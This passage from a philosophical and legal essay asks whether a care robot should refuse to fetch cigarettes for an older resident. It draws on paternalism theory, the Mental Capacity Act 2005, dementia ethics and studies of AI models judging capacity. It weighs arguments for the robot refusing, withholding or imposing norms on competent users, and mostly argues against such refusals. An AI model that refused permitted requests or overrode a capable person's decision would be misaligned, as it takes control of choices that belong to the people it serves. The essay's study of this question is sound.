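| Wants to stop | Soft if craving makes his choice involuntary, otherwise hard | His means, since smoking defeats his own goal of quitting |
| Undecided | Hard, unless the robot only delays him to ask | His ends, which the robot would be choosing for him |
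| Lacks capacity | Soft | Unclear until someone finds out what he cared about |

Whether refusing a cigarette to the resident who wants to stop is soft paternalism depends on how far a craving undermines choice. If addicts never choose voluntarily, refusing the settled smoker would be soft paternalism too, since he may be just as addicted. A defender of refusal who wants to treat the two men differently has to appeal to something besides addiction, such as Frankfurt's point that only one of them wishes he did not want the cigarette.

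### An argument for refusing

Someone who thinks the robot should refuse could argue as follows.

1. Fetching the cigarettes contributes to serious harm to the resident.
2. Avoiding that harm is what he most wants, or what he has most reason to want.
3. A carer should not contribute to a harm that someone most wants, or has most reason, to avoid.
4. So the robot should refuse.

Unlike the guide-dog argument, this one applies even if the resident knows about the danger. It also applies to residents who do not share the robot's health goal, provided they have most reason to share it.

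The first premise depends on how much an old smoker still has to lose. Le, Mendez and Warner (2024) estimated this from American data in *The Benefits of Quitting Smoking at Different Ages*. The first column of figures compares people who keep smoking with people who never smoked.

| Age now | Average years lost by carrying on | Average years regained by quitting | Chance of regaining at least one year |
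|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 5.9 | 1.7 | 23.4% |
| 75 | 4.4 | 0.7 | 14.2% |

The averages combine very unequal results. About three in four of those who quit at 65 gain less than a year. If they gained nothing, the others would have to gain about seven years each to produce the average. For those who quit at 75, the same calculation gives about five years to one person in seven. So a 75-year-old resident who is considering quitting is weighing a daily pleasure against a fairly small chance of living several years longer.

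These figures also leave out much that matters to Mohammed. They describe smokers in general, and he already has respiratory problems. They count years of life but not how easily he would breathe during those years, and easier breathing might be his best reason to stop. They omit the pleasure he would lose and any effect on his depression. They also don't measure what the robot would achieve by refusing, which might only delay his next cigarette until a visitor comes.

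Jackson, Jarvis and West (2024) estimated in *The price of a cigarette* that each cigarette shortens a man's life by about 17 minutes on average. At that rate, smoking one every afternoon for a year would shorten it by about four days. The true loss for such a light smoker is probably greater, because the first cigarette of the day does more than its share of the damage. Hackshaw, Morris and colleagues (2018) found in *Low cigarette consumption and risk of coronary heart disease and stroke* that men who smoke one cigarette a day have nearly half the extra risk of heart disease that men who smoke twenty have.

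Premise 1 is therefore true if the robot fetches cigarettes regularly, but it is hard to defend if the robot fetches them on a single afternoon, unless there is a special danger such as a nearby oxygen supply. A defender of the premise can fairly reply that designers choose how a robot behaves every afternoon.

### What he has most reason to want

The first half of premise 2 fits the resident who wants to stop smoking but not the settled smoker. The same is true of the guide-dog argument's claim about what the resident would rather do. To apply the argument to the settled smoker, we need the second half of premise 2, that he has most reason to avoid the harm whatever he wants.

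Robert Goodin used smoking to defend some official interference in *Permissible Paternalism* (1991). He thought that when the stakes are high, officials may override a preference that fails one of four tests. A smoker's preference is not relevant if he misjudges the risk, not settled if it will soon pass, not preferred if he wishes he did not have it, and not his own if advertisers gave it to him.

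The tests give a good reason to refuse the resident who wants to stop, since he would rather not have his preference for smoking. The undecided resident's preference for smoking probably fails the test of being settled, but a preference for giving up would fail it too, so that test doesn't favour either. The settled smoker passes the first three tests. He might fail the fourth if he took up smoking at sixteen because of a poster, but his liking for it now has sixty years of history apart from the poster. Many people came to like a football club or a brand of tea in a similar way, and few people think a carer should override those tastes.

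Sarah Conly goes further in *Against Autonomy* (2013), which defends coercive paternalism and says the state should ban cigarettes. Conly argues that people are bad at choosing means to their own ends because familiar biases distort their judgement and information does little to correct those biases. A law that stops them from smoking therefore helps them get what they want in the long run. Conly sets four conditions for such a law: the activity must conflict with people's long-term ends, and the law must work, have benefits that outweigh its drawbacks, and be at least as efficient as any alternative.

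Of the philosophers discussed here, Conly gives premise 2 its strongest defence, because she does not claim to know better than smokers what is worth having. But her conditions are hard for a robot to meet. An 82-year-old man's long-term goals may consist largely of having pleasant afternoons. Refusing him cigarettes would mean weeks of withdrawal and possibly a worse depression, and help with quitting might protect his lungs better than refusal would.

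Conly's case also concerns laws, which have to treat millions of people alike. A ban on sales could be justified because it would stop teenagers from starting, even if it made some contented old smokers worse off. A robot serves one man and can ask him about his goals, so treating him as an average smoker is harder to justify. Mill's main practical objection to interference applies too. He thought a person usually knows his own circumstances far better than anyone else does, and that when the public interferes with purely personal conduct, it will probably do so wrongly.

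### Harm that carers may help with

Premise 3 is plausible for harm that the person himself most wants to avoid. It is much less plausible for harm that somebody else has decided he has most reason to avoid, because carers contribute to such harm every day when they butter toast for people with high cholesterol or help unsteady residents out of their chairs. Sorell and Draper (2014), in *Robot carers, ethics, and older people*, describe someone who would rather be bruised for a week than stay seated or use a walker. They think a robot should not interfere with her decision to get up, and that she should be able to switch off its reminders about the walker.

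Feinberg discussed a closer case in *Legal Paternalism* (1971), where Mr Roe asks Dr Doe to prescribe him a drug. In one version, Roe wrongly believes that the drug is harmless, and the doctor has good reason to refuse. In another, he wants it because it will harm him, which raises doubt about whether he is choosing freely. In a third, he accepts that it will harm him but says that the pleasure is worth it. Feinberg found this version much harder to dismiss, because trading health for pleasure need not be irrational. The settled smoker makes the same trade. Cigarettes are easier to defend than the drug in one respect, because he can buy them without a doctor's authority.

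Carers sometimes defend a resident's choice to take a risk by appealing to the dignity of risk, a phrase Robert Perske used in a 1972 article about people with intellectual disabilities. Perske had visited Scandinavian services that let them face more of the ordinary risks of travel, work and daily life than American institutions did. He warned that there can be "dehumanizing indignity in safety", because people who never face a risk have little chance to show what they can do.

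Taking a risk can be dignified because the person's own decision counts, and this applies to an old man who smokes as much as to a young man learning to catch a bus. One might object that learning to catch a bus enlarges a person's life and smoking doesn't. That is a fair criticism of anyone who treats every risk as good for people, but it doesn't make the old man's decision count for less. The phrase "dignity of risk" doesn't tell a carer how large a risk to accept.

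Premise 3 therefore gives more support for refusing the resident who wants to stop smoking than for refusing the settled smoker. Even with the resident who wants to stop, a carer might reasonably think she should remind him of his resolution and then let him decide.

### Limiting his autonomy to protect it

Another defence of refusal appeals to autonomy itself. Jenkins and Draper (2015) conclude in the abstract of *Care, Monitoring, and Companionship* that carers can limit an older person's autonomy in the short term to protect it in the longer term. In the paper's conclusion, however, they report this as an idea that their focus group participants were open to, which doesn't show that the participants were right.

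For Mohammed, the argument would be that smoking may soon make him too breathless to leave his room, so refusing him now leaves him freer next year. However, Sorell and Draper distinguish autonomy, which is choosing for oneself and acting on the choice, from independence, which is being able to do so without other people's consent, help or resources. In their example, a man who chooses to be a sailor but needs a shipping company to employ him is autonomous but not independent. Breathlessness would mainly reduce Mohammed's independence, since he could still decide how to spend his day if someone pushed his wheelchair. The argument has some force, though, because a stroke that damaged his ability to decide would reduce his autonomy as well.

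The limit would also have to be temporary. A physiotherapist who presses a patient to do six weeks of exercises can say when the pressure will end. The robot's objection to cigarettes has no end date, so an old man may die before he regains the freedom it was meant to preserve.

### When declining to help prevents someone from acting

In many cases, a robot's refusal would not interfere with the resident, though we have assumed so far that it does. A friend who won't buy a man cigarettes has not restricted his liberty, since the man can still walk to the shop. If interference requires stopping a person from doing something, a robot that declines to fetch a bag for a resident arguably leaves him as free as he was before.

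Seana Shiffrin proposes a wider definition in *Paternalism, Unconscionability Doctrine, and Accommodation* (2000). She says a person acts paternalistically when she substitutes her judgement for someone else's about a matter that is properly his to control, because she thinks her judgement is better. This can include refusing to help. Someone who refuses to help a friend put up shelves because it would do him good to manage alone is being paternalistic, but she isn't if she refuses because she is tired. On this definition, if the designers made the robot refuse because they trust their own judgement about Mohammed's health more than they trust his, the refusal is paternalistic even if he could easily fetch the bag himself.

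Shiffrin's definition identifies what might be insulting about a refusal. It is less useful for judging how much the refusal affects the resident, which depends largely on what else he can do. Suppose two residents want to smoke, but their bags are in the next room. One can walk there in a minute, so the robot's refusal amounts to disapproval. The other cannot leave his chair, so if no one else will help, the same refusal prevents him from smoking.

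The bag also belongs to Mohammed. Declining to buy a man something is different from leaving his own possessions where he can't reach them, especially if he never agreed to keep them in another room. If a nurse had put the bag there to tidy up, the robot's refusal would come close to confiscating it.

Robots can increase this kind of dependence. Leineweber, Keusgen and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical Aspects of the Use of Social Robots in Elderly Care*, reviewed 248 publications and found both the hope that robots will make older people less dependent on other people and the worry that they will make them more dependent on technology. Suppose a care assistant used to bring Mohammed his bag when he asked, and the home replaced her with a robot that won't. He has lost help he used to have, even though the robot only declines to act. Jang, Carrington and Begel (2026) want designers of assistive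 technology to consider power explicitly, including who gets to decide. If the manufacturer decides whether the robot carries his bag, Mohammed has less power even though the robot can give him more help.

### Freedoms that frail adults keep

Sorell and Draper argue that frailty should not reduce an adult's freedom to run his own life. They wrote for ACCOMPANY, a European project that adapted the Care-O-bot robot as a companion for older people living alone, and they assumed its users could still make their own decisions. They argue roughly that we let able-bodied adults take risks and make their own mistakes, so to treat older adults differently, we would need a reason to think age makes them less able to run their lives. Slower movement and worse memory aren't good enough reasons, since we don't take control away from younger people who are injured or forgetful. Needing help isn't a good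 enough reason either. A middle-aged man may depend on his daughter for meals and laundry, but that doesn't entitle her to stop him from seeing friends she disapproves of.

They list six values for a care robot: autonomy, independence, enablement, safety, privacy and social connectedness. They argue that when these conflict, autonomy should normally prevail, even over safety, unless the person risks major harm. They want the threshold for major harm to be fairly high, because a low one would leave older people with very little freedom. They find it difficult to say which decisions carers may veto, but they put the burden of proof on the carer.

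The framework does not give a simple answer about smoking. Sorell and Draper place a robot that helps its user to eat, drink or smoke too much between two extremes, a user who won't cooperate at all and a robot that obeys every order. One cigarette is well below their threshold, while years of smoking with bad lungs may be above it. Their comparison with younger adults is more helpful. A man of 45 with equally bad lungs could buy cigarettes and smoke them in his garden, and few people would think his family had the right to stop him.

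A critic could answer that the younger man is only free from interference. Nobody has to carry his cigarettes to him, so Mohammed would be equally free if everyone left him alone. But Sorell and Draper extend these freedoms to frail people where a technology can make up for physical decline. If the robot is there to do what Mohammed's legs used to do, that includes getting to the bag. This reply is good for a robot that serves him in his own home, but weaker for a care home's robot, which the home may have bought mainly to help its staff.

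Sorell and Draper do allow some refusals. They discuss a case from Amanda Sharkey and Noel Sharkey in which a user orders a lifting robot to drop him from a high balcony. The robot should refuse even if he has decided freely, because it could not normally tell that he had. A robot may be just as unsure whether the smoker has decided freely, but it can ask him and correct a mistake later. Sorell and Draper also say that a robot may decline tasks a person could reasonably do for herself, especially if she agreed to this when the robot arrived. That could justify making a resident walk to his bag, but not keeping it from someone who can't walk.

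### A nurse's conscience and a robot's

A human carer might refuse for another reason. A nurse whose husband died of lung cancer could tell Mohammed, "I'm sorry, I can't be the one who brings you those." She can decline to take part without thinking he is wrong to smoke. By Shiffrin's definition this isn't paternalism, because she isn't substituting her judgement about his life for his. Shiffrin defends courts that refuse to enforce grossly unfair contracts on similar grounds: the state may not want to assist exploitation, whatever it thinks of the weaker party's judgement.

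A present-day robot has not been bereaved and, as far as anyone knows, has no integrity to protect. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) argue that robots may take over the parts of care that aim at an external result, such as moving a patient safely from bed to wheelchair. They are more cautious about the parts whose value lies in how a carer does them, because good care needs a moral agent who can take responsibility. They don't discuss cigarettes, but their distinction seems to allow a robot to carry the shopping bag while leaving it to a person to refuse a man something he wants and answer to him for it.

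In *Moral Difference between Humans and Robots*, Ho argues that, other things being equal, paternalism is harder to justify when a robot does it than when a human does. Following P. F. Strawson, he holds that people by default stand in relationships where they expect goodwill from one another and respond with gratitude or resentment. This gives any human being some reason to step in when another is in trouble. Ho compares a passer-by and a robot who each stop a seriously ill man called Tom from killing himself. Even if both are justified, the passer-by acts out of care, and Tom can meaningfully resent or forgive her. His anger at the robot is pointless because it has no will, good or bad.

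Ho considers the objection that people deploy robots, so Tom can resent those people instead, and agrees that they are the right target. In a care home, that concession weakens the contrast between a robot's refusal and a person's, because Mohammed may know the manager by name and can complain to her tomorrow. Some residents might also find a refusal less humiliating from a machine than from a 25-year-old nurse. Ho's argument gives a reason to prefer a human refusal to a robot's, but other considerations could outweigh it.

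A robot might refuse a request on grounds of its manufacturer's conscience. The manufacturer might sincerely object to its machines carrying tobacco, just as a shopkeeper might object to selling it. When a nurse refuses on grounds of conscience, the resident can usually ask a colleague. But if robots have replaced the colleagues, and every robot in the building follows the same company's objections, the resident may have nobody else to ask. Such a refusal is easiest to accept when the robot passes the request to a person who is free to agree to it.

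### Warnings from robot ethics

In *Granny and the Robots* (2010), the Sharkeys feared a slippery slope towards "authoritarian robotics". A robot that watches for danger can start by warning an old person, then stop her, and eventually make her a prisoner in her own home. The fear has some basis, since Mirsky and Stone want their robot guide to use reasonable force at a dangerous crossing. *Responsible Personalisation* (Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues, 2026) cites healthcare research in which people followed instructions more readily from a physical robot than from a tablet, although other studies found no difference in trust. Even a polite suggestion of gum may therefore carry some authority.

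Designers could answer the Sharkeys by allowing the robot to decline a request but not to restrain a resident. It could leave the bag where it is, but never take a cigarette from a resident's hand or block a door. This rule would stop the slide toward restraint for residents who can walk. It would protect the man who can't leave his chair less, because for him a refusal has much the same effect as restraint.

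In *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots*, Coggins and Steinert (2023) criticise the different ambition of making robots good by having them follow social norms. Somebody has to select the norms, and will naturally choose ones that seem beneficial. The robot may then impose these on people who never accepted them. Coggins and Steinert imagine a robot that ignores any command containing a swear word, and robots standing in for doctors or nurses that order people to lose weight. "Don't give cigarettes to a man with bad lungs" could easily be selected as a norm, since many people in a care home would agree with it.

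Every robot follows some norm, even one that fetches whatever its user asks for, but some norms are more intrusive than others. A robot that lowers its voice at night regulates only itself. Coggins and Steinert worry about robots that also regulate the user, by withholding help until he behaves as others think he should. A resident could also choose the norm himself, as the resident who wants to stop may have done.

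Ghosh and colleagues examine ableist paternalism, the assumption that disabled people need saving or supervising just because they are disabled. They describe María, who has had a stroke and lives alone. Her son offers her a robot that would send him alerts about her health, and she doesn't want it. They trace the risk of paternalism to unequal power, the design process and the robot's behaviour, and plan a checklist for designers. A care home could reply that it refuses Mohammed because of his lungs, and would refuse an athlete with the same lungs. If so, its motive isn't ableist in this sense. But the athlete wouldn't need the robot, so in practice the policy would restrict only people with disabilities. Ghosh and colleagues also accept that good care sometimes means overriding a person's decision, as when someone with dementia is in danger. That exception would cover some requests from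 the resident who lacks capacity.

Liedo proposes the strictest rule, that robots for competent older people should never act paternalistically on their own, although they may take part in paternalism that humans supervise and take responsibility for. Her example is a user who should avoid salt. A relative might be justified in trying to keep it out of the user's meals, but a robot would not be, partly for Ho's reasons and partly because the user has other people around her who can handle the disagreement. Liedo also worries about ageism, since people tend to underestimate how well older adults can decide for themselves.

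The exception for supervised paternalism could undermine the rule. If a nurse gives the robot a standing order never to bring cigarettes and then forgets about it, a human made the decision but no one is supervising it. The rule would be stronger if the nurse had to consider each refusal, or at least review them often. Liedo was writing about people in their own homes who don't depend on others for their daily needs. Suppose one of them asks for his cigarettes when no carer is due until evening and his daughter isn't answering the phone. The robot would have to bring them, because it may not overrule him by itself.

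## Decision-making capacity and unwise choices

Liedo's rule against robots overruling people applies only to competent users, so someone has to determine who is competent. Many legal systems have a test for this. In England and Wales, the test is whether a person can make a particular decision when it has to be made, not whether they are competent in general.

### The test in England and Wales

The *Mental Capacity Act 2005* begins with five principles.

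1. Others must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes that he lacks it.
2. They must take all practicable steps to help him decide before they treat him as unable to.
3. They must not treat him as unable to decide merely because his decision is unwise.
4. If he lacks capacity, whatever they do for him must be in his best interests.
5. Before acting, they must consider whether something less restrictive would work as well.

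Under section 2 of the *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a person lacks capacity if they are unable to make the decision because of an impairment or disturbance of their mind or brain. They are unable to make it if they cannot understand the relevant information, retain it, use or weigh it, or communicate their decision. Retaining the information for a short time can be enough. NHS England's *Guidance to support implementation of the Mental Capacity Act in acute trusts* tells staff to test these abilities first and look for a cause only if the person cannot decide. This order makes it harder for staff to conclude that someone lacks capacity from a diagnosis alone.

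A resident may therefore be able to decide about a cigarette but not about selling his house, and he may lose either ability during a fever and regain it a week later. According to *Mental Capacity Act 2005*, a guide from the mental health charity Mind, friends and family can assess capacity for everyday decisions, but a doctor may need to assess it for harder ones. *Mental Capacity for Care Providers* (2026), a guidance note from the barristers at 39 Essex Chambers, distinguishes between considering capacity informally as part of good care and recording a formal assessment. A decision to smoke one cigarette would probably need only informal consideration.

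Capacity is a threshold, so someone who barely passes the test has the same right to decide as someone who passes easily. The standard of proof is the balance of probabilities, so a carer who thinks there is a 30% chance that a resident lacks capacity must treat him as having it. A robot that maximised expected value might count that 30% chance as a reason to refuse his request.

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others and obliges states to help them exercise it. Aydogan, Sevindik and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Decision Support in Legal Capacity Assessment*, credit the convention with promoting supported decision-making, in which a helper explains the options but the person still decides. In 2014 the UN committee that monitors the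 convention argued that capacity tests like the English one discriminate against disabled people. If nobody can discover what a person wants despite real effort, the committee would have carers follow the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences instead of their best interests. English law also requires carers to help first, so the two systems would handle most requests for a cigarette alike, but they differ when that help fails.

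### What Mohammed would have to understand

The relevant information includes the reasonably foreseeable consequences of deciding either way. For a man with Mohammed's lungs, this would probably include the following:

- Smoking may worsen his breathing and shorten his life.
- A flame is dangerous near an oxygen supply.
- The home forbids smoking, so breaking the rule could cause trouble over his place there.
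- He could try nicotine gum or get help with stopping.
- Going without may leave him irritable or low.

The resident needs to understand only the gist, explained in words that suit him. If the robot tested him on percentages, it would be demanding more than the law requires.

It is harder to judge whether he can weigh this information. In a 2015 case about a woman refusing kidney dialysis, Mr Justice MacDonald held that someone who can use a piece of information may still choose to give it no weight. 39 Essex Chambers' *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB* (2020) quotes the passage in its summary of a later case. By this standard, Mohammed could understand everything about his lungs and still decide that it doesn't matter to him this afternoon. The table lists some things he might say.

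| What Mohammed might say | What it suggests |
|---|---|
| He knows it is bad for his chest and would rather have the smoke | He understands the risk and has weighed it |
| His father smoked until he was ninety, so the doctors are exaggerating | He is probably too optimistic, but that doesn't show incapacity |
| There is nothing wrong with his lungs, even after a nurse has explained the diagnosis | He may be unable to understand or use the information, and someone should find out why |
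| He hopes the cigarettes kill him, because he deserves it | Depression may be distorting how he weighs the risk, and a clinician should see him soon |

Only the last answer makes his depression a reason to doubt his capacity. The Act does not allow anyone to infer incapacity merely from a condition, such as depression, that might lead others to make unjustified assumptions about a person's capacity. Depression can interfere with a decision if, for example, it leaves someone unable to believe that his future matters. But many people want a small comfort when they feel low, and wanting one does not show that they cannot decide.

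Thomas Grisso and Paul Appelbaum tested people hospitalized with depression for *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study* (1995), and about three quarters performed adequately on every measure of decision-making. Although the study tested decisions about treatment rather than tobacco use, a robot that treated depression as proof of incapacity would probably be wrong about most people who have it.

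### Whether craving can take capacity away

The later case concerned PB, a man of 52 with alcohol-related brain damage and chronic lung disease. He lived in supported accommodation and could not leave without an escort, a rule meant to keep him from alcohol. He wanted to stay there but drink in moderation. Staff had tried letting him drink, and he had come back drunk and abusive several times.

In *London Borough of Tower Hamlets v PB*, a psychiatrist first concluded that PB had capacity because PB accepted that heavy drinking could kill him. The psychiatrist later changed his mind on the grounds that PB could not appreciate that he had no control over his drinking. Mr Justice Hayden disagreed and found that PB had capacity, writing that "Misguided paternalism has no place in the Court of Protection". PB's plan to drink moderately would probably fail, but he understood what would follow if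 it did. Hayden gave the example of smoking, which many people do even though the medical facts suggest that nobody should.

The case is only indirect evidence about a request for a cigarette, because the court was deciding where PB should live and what care he should have. Hayden also declined to give general guidance on addiction. As 39 Essex Chambers point out, capacity to decide about drinking seldom matters in isolation. The question is usually whether the person understands how drinking affects another decision, such as where to live. For Mohammed, the equivalent question would be whether he understands that he could lose his room if he smokes indoors.

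Others think addiction removes the choice altogether. Scott Ballin, a former chairman of the US Coalition on Smoking or Health, told a writer for *Reason* magazine that because smoking is addictive, people "don't have the choice to smoke or not to smoke." In *Cynthia's Dilemma* (2002), the philosopher Louis Charland made the more careful argument that people addicted to heroin could not competently consent to receive it in a trial, because the addiction shapes how they value the options. They might recite every risk correctly without the risks affecting their decision.

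In *Addiction and Autonomy* (2006), Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied that addictive desires are simply strong desires for pleasure, no different in kind from other appetites. Ballin's claim is also hard to reconcile with the fact that most older Americans who ever smoked have quit. If addiction always removed capacity, hardly any regular smoker could validly decide to smoke, and the unwise-decision principle would be useless in one of the cases where people most need it.

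A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain is the reason he cannot decide. Harrop-Griffiths (2020), in *Alcohol and capacity*, writes that one of the important points raised by PB's case was whether alcohol dependence is such an impairment. A court would have to answer the same question about nicotine dependence before it could find that a craving alone left Mohammed without capacity to make the decision.

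Charland's argument may still be right about some people at some moments. A man in severe withdrawal might be unable to think about anything except the cigarette, but able to discuss it an hour later. Others must help him decide before they conclude that he can't, so someone could offer him nicotine gum to ease the craving and then ask what he wants. The gum would then help him decide, whereas Paster and colleagues' robot offers it instead of what he asked for.

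The resident who wants to stop smoking doesn't lack capacity just because he gives in. He knows the risk, and he may weigh it, decide against the cigarette and then ask for it anyway. People with capacity often break their resolutions in this way.

### A woman who has forgotten that she gave up

Elsie, a hypothetical 84-year-old resident, quit smoking at 60. She now has dementia, does not remember quitting, and asks the robot for her cigarettes.

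Elsie may still be able to decide whether to smoke, even though she has forgotten that she stopped. A carer could tell her that she stopped years ago and explain what smoking might do to her now, and should choose a good time to do so. *Designing Consent Processes for Research With Older Adults* suggests that researchers avoid late afternoons and evenings with people who have dementia, because symptoms can worsen then. If Elsie follows the explanation for a few minutes and says that she would still like a cigarette, she may well have capacity, and the robot should treat her like the settled smoker.

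Suppose, though, that she can't follow it at any time of day. Ronald Dworkin (not the Gerald Dworkin who defined paternalism) discussed such conflicts in *Life's Dominion* (1993). He distinguished experiential interests, such as enjoying a meal, from critical interests, which concern what makes a person's life good as a whole. He thought people have a right to shape their lives by their own values, and that decisions they make while competent keep their authority after dementia takes that ability away. He considered Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had found remarkably happy. Dworkin argued that if she had earlier signed a document refusing life-saving treatment in this condition, respecting her autonomy would mean following it.

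In *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995), Rebecca Dresser doubted that most people care as much as Dworkin supposed about the overall shape of their lives. She also argued that people who decide in advance don't know what dementia will be like for them. A competent patient who learns something new can change her mind, but Margo no longer can. Dresser also drew on the view that a person's identity depends on psychological connections over time. If dementia has broken most of these, it is unclear why the earlier woman should control what happens to the present one. Dresser thought carers should attend to the interests Margo has now.

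Neither of them wrote about robots and cigarettes, but their views suggest what the robot should do for Elsie.

| What is true of Elsie | On Dworkin's view | On Dresser's view |
|---|---|---|
| She was proud of stopping, and a cigarette would please her now | Don't fetch it, and find another way to please her | Fetch it if someone can keep her safe |
| She stopped only because of the price, and a cigarette would please her now | Her earlier values give little reason to refuse | Fetch it if someone can keep her safe |
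| Smoke now makes her cough and frightens her | Don't fetch it | Don't fetch it |

Dworkin's approach requires knowing why she stopped. Her daughter may remember, but a recently installed robot will have no record of it. Dresser's approach requires knowing how smoking would affect her now. Her request may not be a good guide to this, because after 24 years her body no longer depends on nicotine and the first cigarette might just make her dizzy. It could also start a new addiction, so her present interests extend beyond the cigarette's immediate effects.

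Dworkin's argument seems strongest when the earlier decision was important to her and refusing her present request causes her little distress. If she forgets the request as soon as someone walks with her in the garden, a carer can respect both her earlier decision and her present feelings. If she asks in distress every hour, Dresser's argument becomes much stronger.

Agnieszka Jaworska offered an alternative to both in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, even if they can no longer work out how to act on those values. If Elsie says that smoking was what she and her sister did together, she may be expressing a value as well as a craving.

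Under English law, a carer working out Elsie's best interests must consider her past and present wishes and feelings, and the beliefs and values that would probably influence her if she had capacity. The Act draws particular attention to written statements she made while she had capacity, which could include an agreement with the robot. But it does not rank these considerations, so it does not settle the dispute between Dworkin and Dresser. The UN committee's standard does not settle it either, because her lasting will may be never to smoke again while her present preference is for a cigarette.

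### How well AI judges capacity

Aydogan and colleagues compared three AI models with medical boards in Türkiye. Courts had referred 234 people to a hospital, where a board of three specialists recommended what legal protection each needed, if any. Between December 2025 and January 2026, the researchers gave the models written summaries of the cases. The models matched the boards' recommendations in 79.5% to 86.3% of cases. A program that always recommended full guardianship would have matched them in 65.8%.

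The table shows how often each model agreed with the boards. It leaves out the one case that concerned addiction or mismanagement of money.

| The board recommended | Cases | ChatGPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude 4.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No guardianship | 34 | 91.2% | 94.1% | 97.1% |
| A legal adviser | 18 | 16.7% | 77.8% | 16.7% |
| Guardianship for age, disability or illness, at the person's own request | 27 | 29.6% | 29.6% | 22.2% |
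| Full guardianship | 154 | 97.4% | 95.5% | 92.9% |

For the 45 people in the two middle rows, Gemini 3 Pro matched the board's recommendation in 22 cases, ChatGPT-5.2 in 11 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet in nine. When the board had recommended guardianship at the person's own request, the models usually chose full guardianship instead. Aydogan and colleagues suspect that the models gave too much weight to diagnoses and too little to the abilities people still had. But the summaries also left out whether the person had asked for guardianship, so the models had no way to check whether the legal requirement for that measure was met.

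A care robot would face a different task. The models used notes prepared by specialists to answer a question about guardianship in general. The robot would have to gather its own evidence from a man who is annoyed about his bag, then judge whether he has the capacity to make one particular decision that afternoon.

Human assessors are not very consistent either. Without a standard procedure, physicians can differ widely over what counts as capacity in people with Alzheimer's disease, according to *Medical Decision‐Making Capacity in Early‐Stage Alzheimer Patients*. The MacCAT-T, a widely accepted interview for assessing capacity to make treatment decisions, relies heavily on verbal recall, and *Standardization of criteria in MacCAT‐T and MacCAT‐CR for monoclonal anti–beta‐amyloid antibodies* warns that this might disadvantage people with dementia.

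*Language Models Reproduce Human Reductionist Bias and Decision Inconsistency* (Wodziński, Wodzińska and colleagues, 2026) compared 35 physicians and psychologists with seven AI models on cases of neurodevelopmental disorders. In both groups, ratings of how well patients functioned were not significantly related to decisions about who should get support. The models described themselves as more intellectually humble than the experts did, but their self-described humility was unrelated to how consistent their decisions were. A robot that says it is unsure about Mohammed's capacity may therefore be no more reliable than one that doesn't.

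AI does better at recognising symptoms. In *Benchmarking large language models against practicing clinicians on psychopathological assessment*, GPT-5.1 read the transcript of a simulated interview with a depressed patient and rated the symptoms with an accuracy of 0.81, compared with an average of 0.79 for early-career clinicians who watched the recording. A robot with this ability might correctly identify that Mohammed is depressed, but that would not establish whether he has the capacity to decide about smoking.

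### Two ways to be wrong

When few people lack capacity, even a good screening tool can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose, hypothetically, that a robot flags 90% of the residents who cannot make a decision and wrongly flags 10% of those who can. Estimates of incapacity range from about 2.8% among healthy older people to 68% among patients with learning disabilities, according to *Weak-Supervision Expectation–Maximization Framework for Identifying Decisional Vulnerability in Older Emergency Department Patients*. At 2.8%, only about one in five of the people the robot flagged would lack capacity. In a dementia unit where 40% of residents lacked capacity, six in seven of those flagged would lack it.

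If carers treat a capable man as incapable, he loses control of the decision and may struggle to regain it, because they may interpret his protests as symptoms. *Unlawful deprivation of liberty and the retrospective effect of AGNI* (Kitzinger, 2026) describes a case in which someone turned out to have capacity despite an official authorisation to detain them. Few judgments of this kind have been published, so it is hard to know how often this happens.

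If carers treat a man who lacks capacity as capable, he may come to harm through a choice that doesn't reflect his values. The harm depends on what he asked for. One cigarette on a garden bench with a nurse nearby would do him little harm, but a lighter beside an oxygen supply could kill him and his neighbours. In the garden case, wrongly refusing a capable man is probably the worse mistake, particularly if the robot then keeps a record that he cannot decide.

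### What a robot may do with its doubts

Liedo analyses ROB-IN, a robot from a publicly funded Spanish project. It is meant to bring older people things at home, help them eat and drink, and collect information for their carers. Liedo relies on a relational account of autonomy, which holds that people become able to run their own lives partly through relationships that give them information, confidence and support. A person who can decide well may stop trusting his own judgement if nobody else trusts it. A robot that responded to every request with a memory test could therefore weaken the person's ability to decide, which the test was meant to check.

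Liedo defines well-being as wider possibilities for pleasure and health. Smoking can give pleasure but harms health, so the definition doesn't determine what ROB-IN should do, and the decision depends on her rule against paternalism without human supervision. The rule doesn't cover users who lose capacity, because Liedo says they would no longer be suitable for this kind of robot. Sorell and Draper leave such users out too. Dementia usually develops gradually, and Elsie might lose the ability to manage her medicines a year before she loses the ability to decide about smoking, with the robot still in her home throughout that year.

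During that time, the robot could check that Elsie is wearing her hearing aid, explain again in shorter sentences, or return to the question in the morning, all without deciding that she lacks capacity. If it still had doubts, it could tell a nurse exactly what she said and leave the nurse to interpret it. Until the nurse responds, it should presume that Elsie can decide, unless waiting would prevent an immediate danger such as a flame near oxygen. Liedo also recommends giving users a high level of control over what carers and relatives learn, so the robot should tell Elsie about such reports and agree with her in advance who receives them.

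Even a plain report can be wrong. 39 Essex Chambers' *Mental Capacity Report* (2026) repeats a social worker's account of an AI transcription tool whose summary indicated that a client had suicidal thoughts, although the client had never mentioned any. The report calls relying on AI to complete capacity assessments "profoundly problematic", even with a human involved. The nurse herself would therefore have to talk to Elsie. The Act protects carers from liability only if they take reasonable steps to establish whether the person lacks capacity and reasonably believe that the person does. A warning on a robot's screen would probably not be enough.

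## Whose instructions the robot follows: resident, family, care home or manufacturer

Suppose a nurse talks to Mohammed and concludes that he can decide about smoking. His decision doesn't bind the woman in the next room or the assistant who changes his sheets, and they may object for reasons other than his health. The robot may also have instructions from his daughter, the manager, its manufacturer and the company that trained its AI model.

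### Smoke, fire and oxygen

In 2006 the US Surgeon General concluded that no level of exposure to second-hand smoke is free of risk. A neighbour who shares the day room with Mohammed would breathe some of his smoke every afternoon without having chosen to. Staff are exposed only during their shifts, but they may visit several smokers in each one. If a man's room is smoky, a care assistant still can't easily refuse to help him out of the bath.

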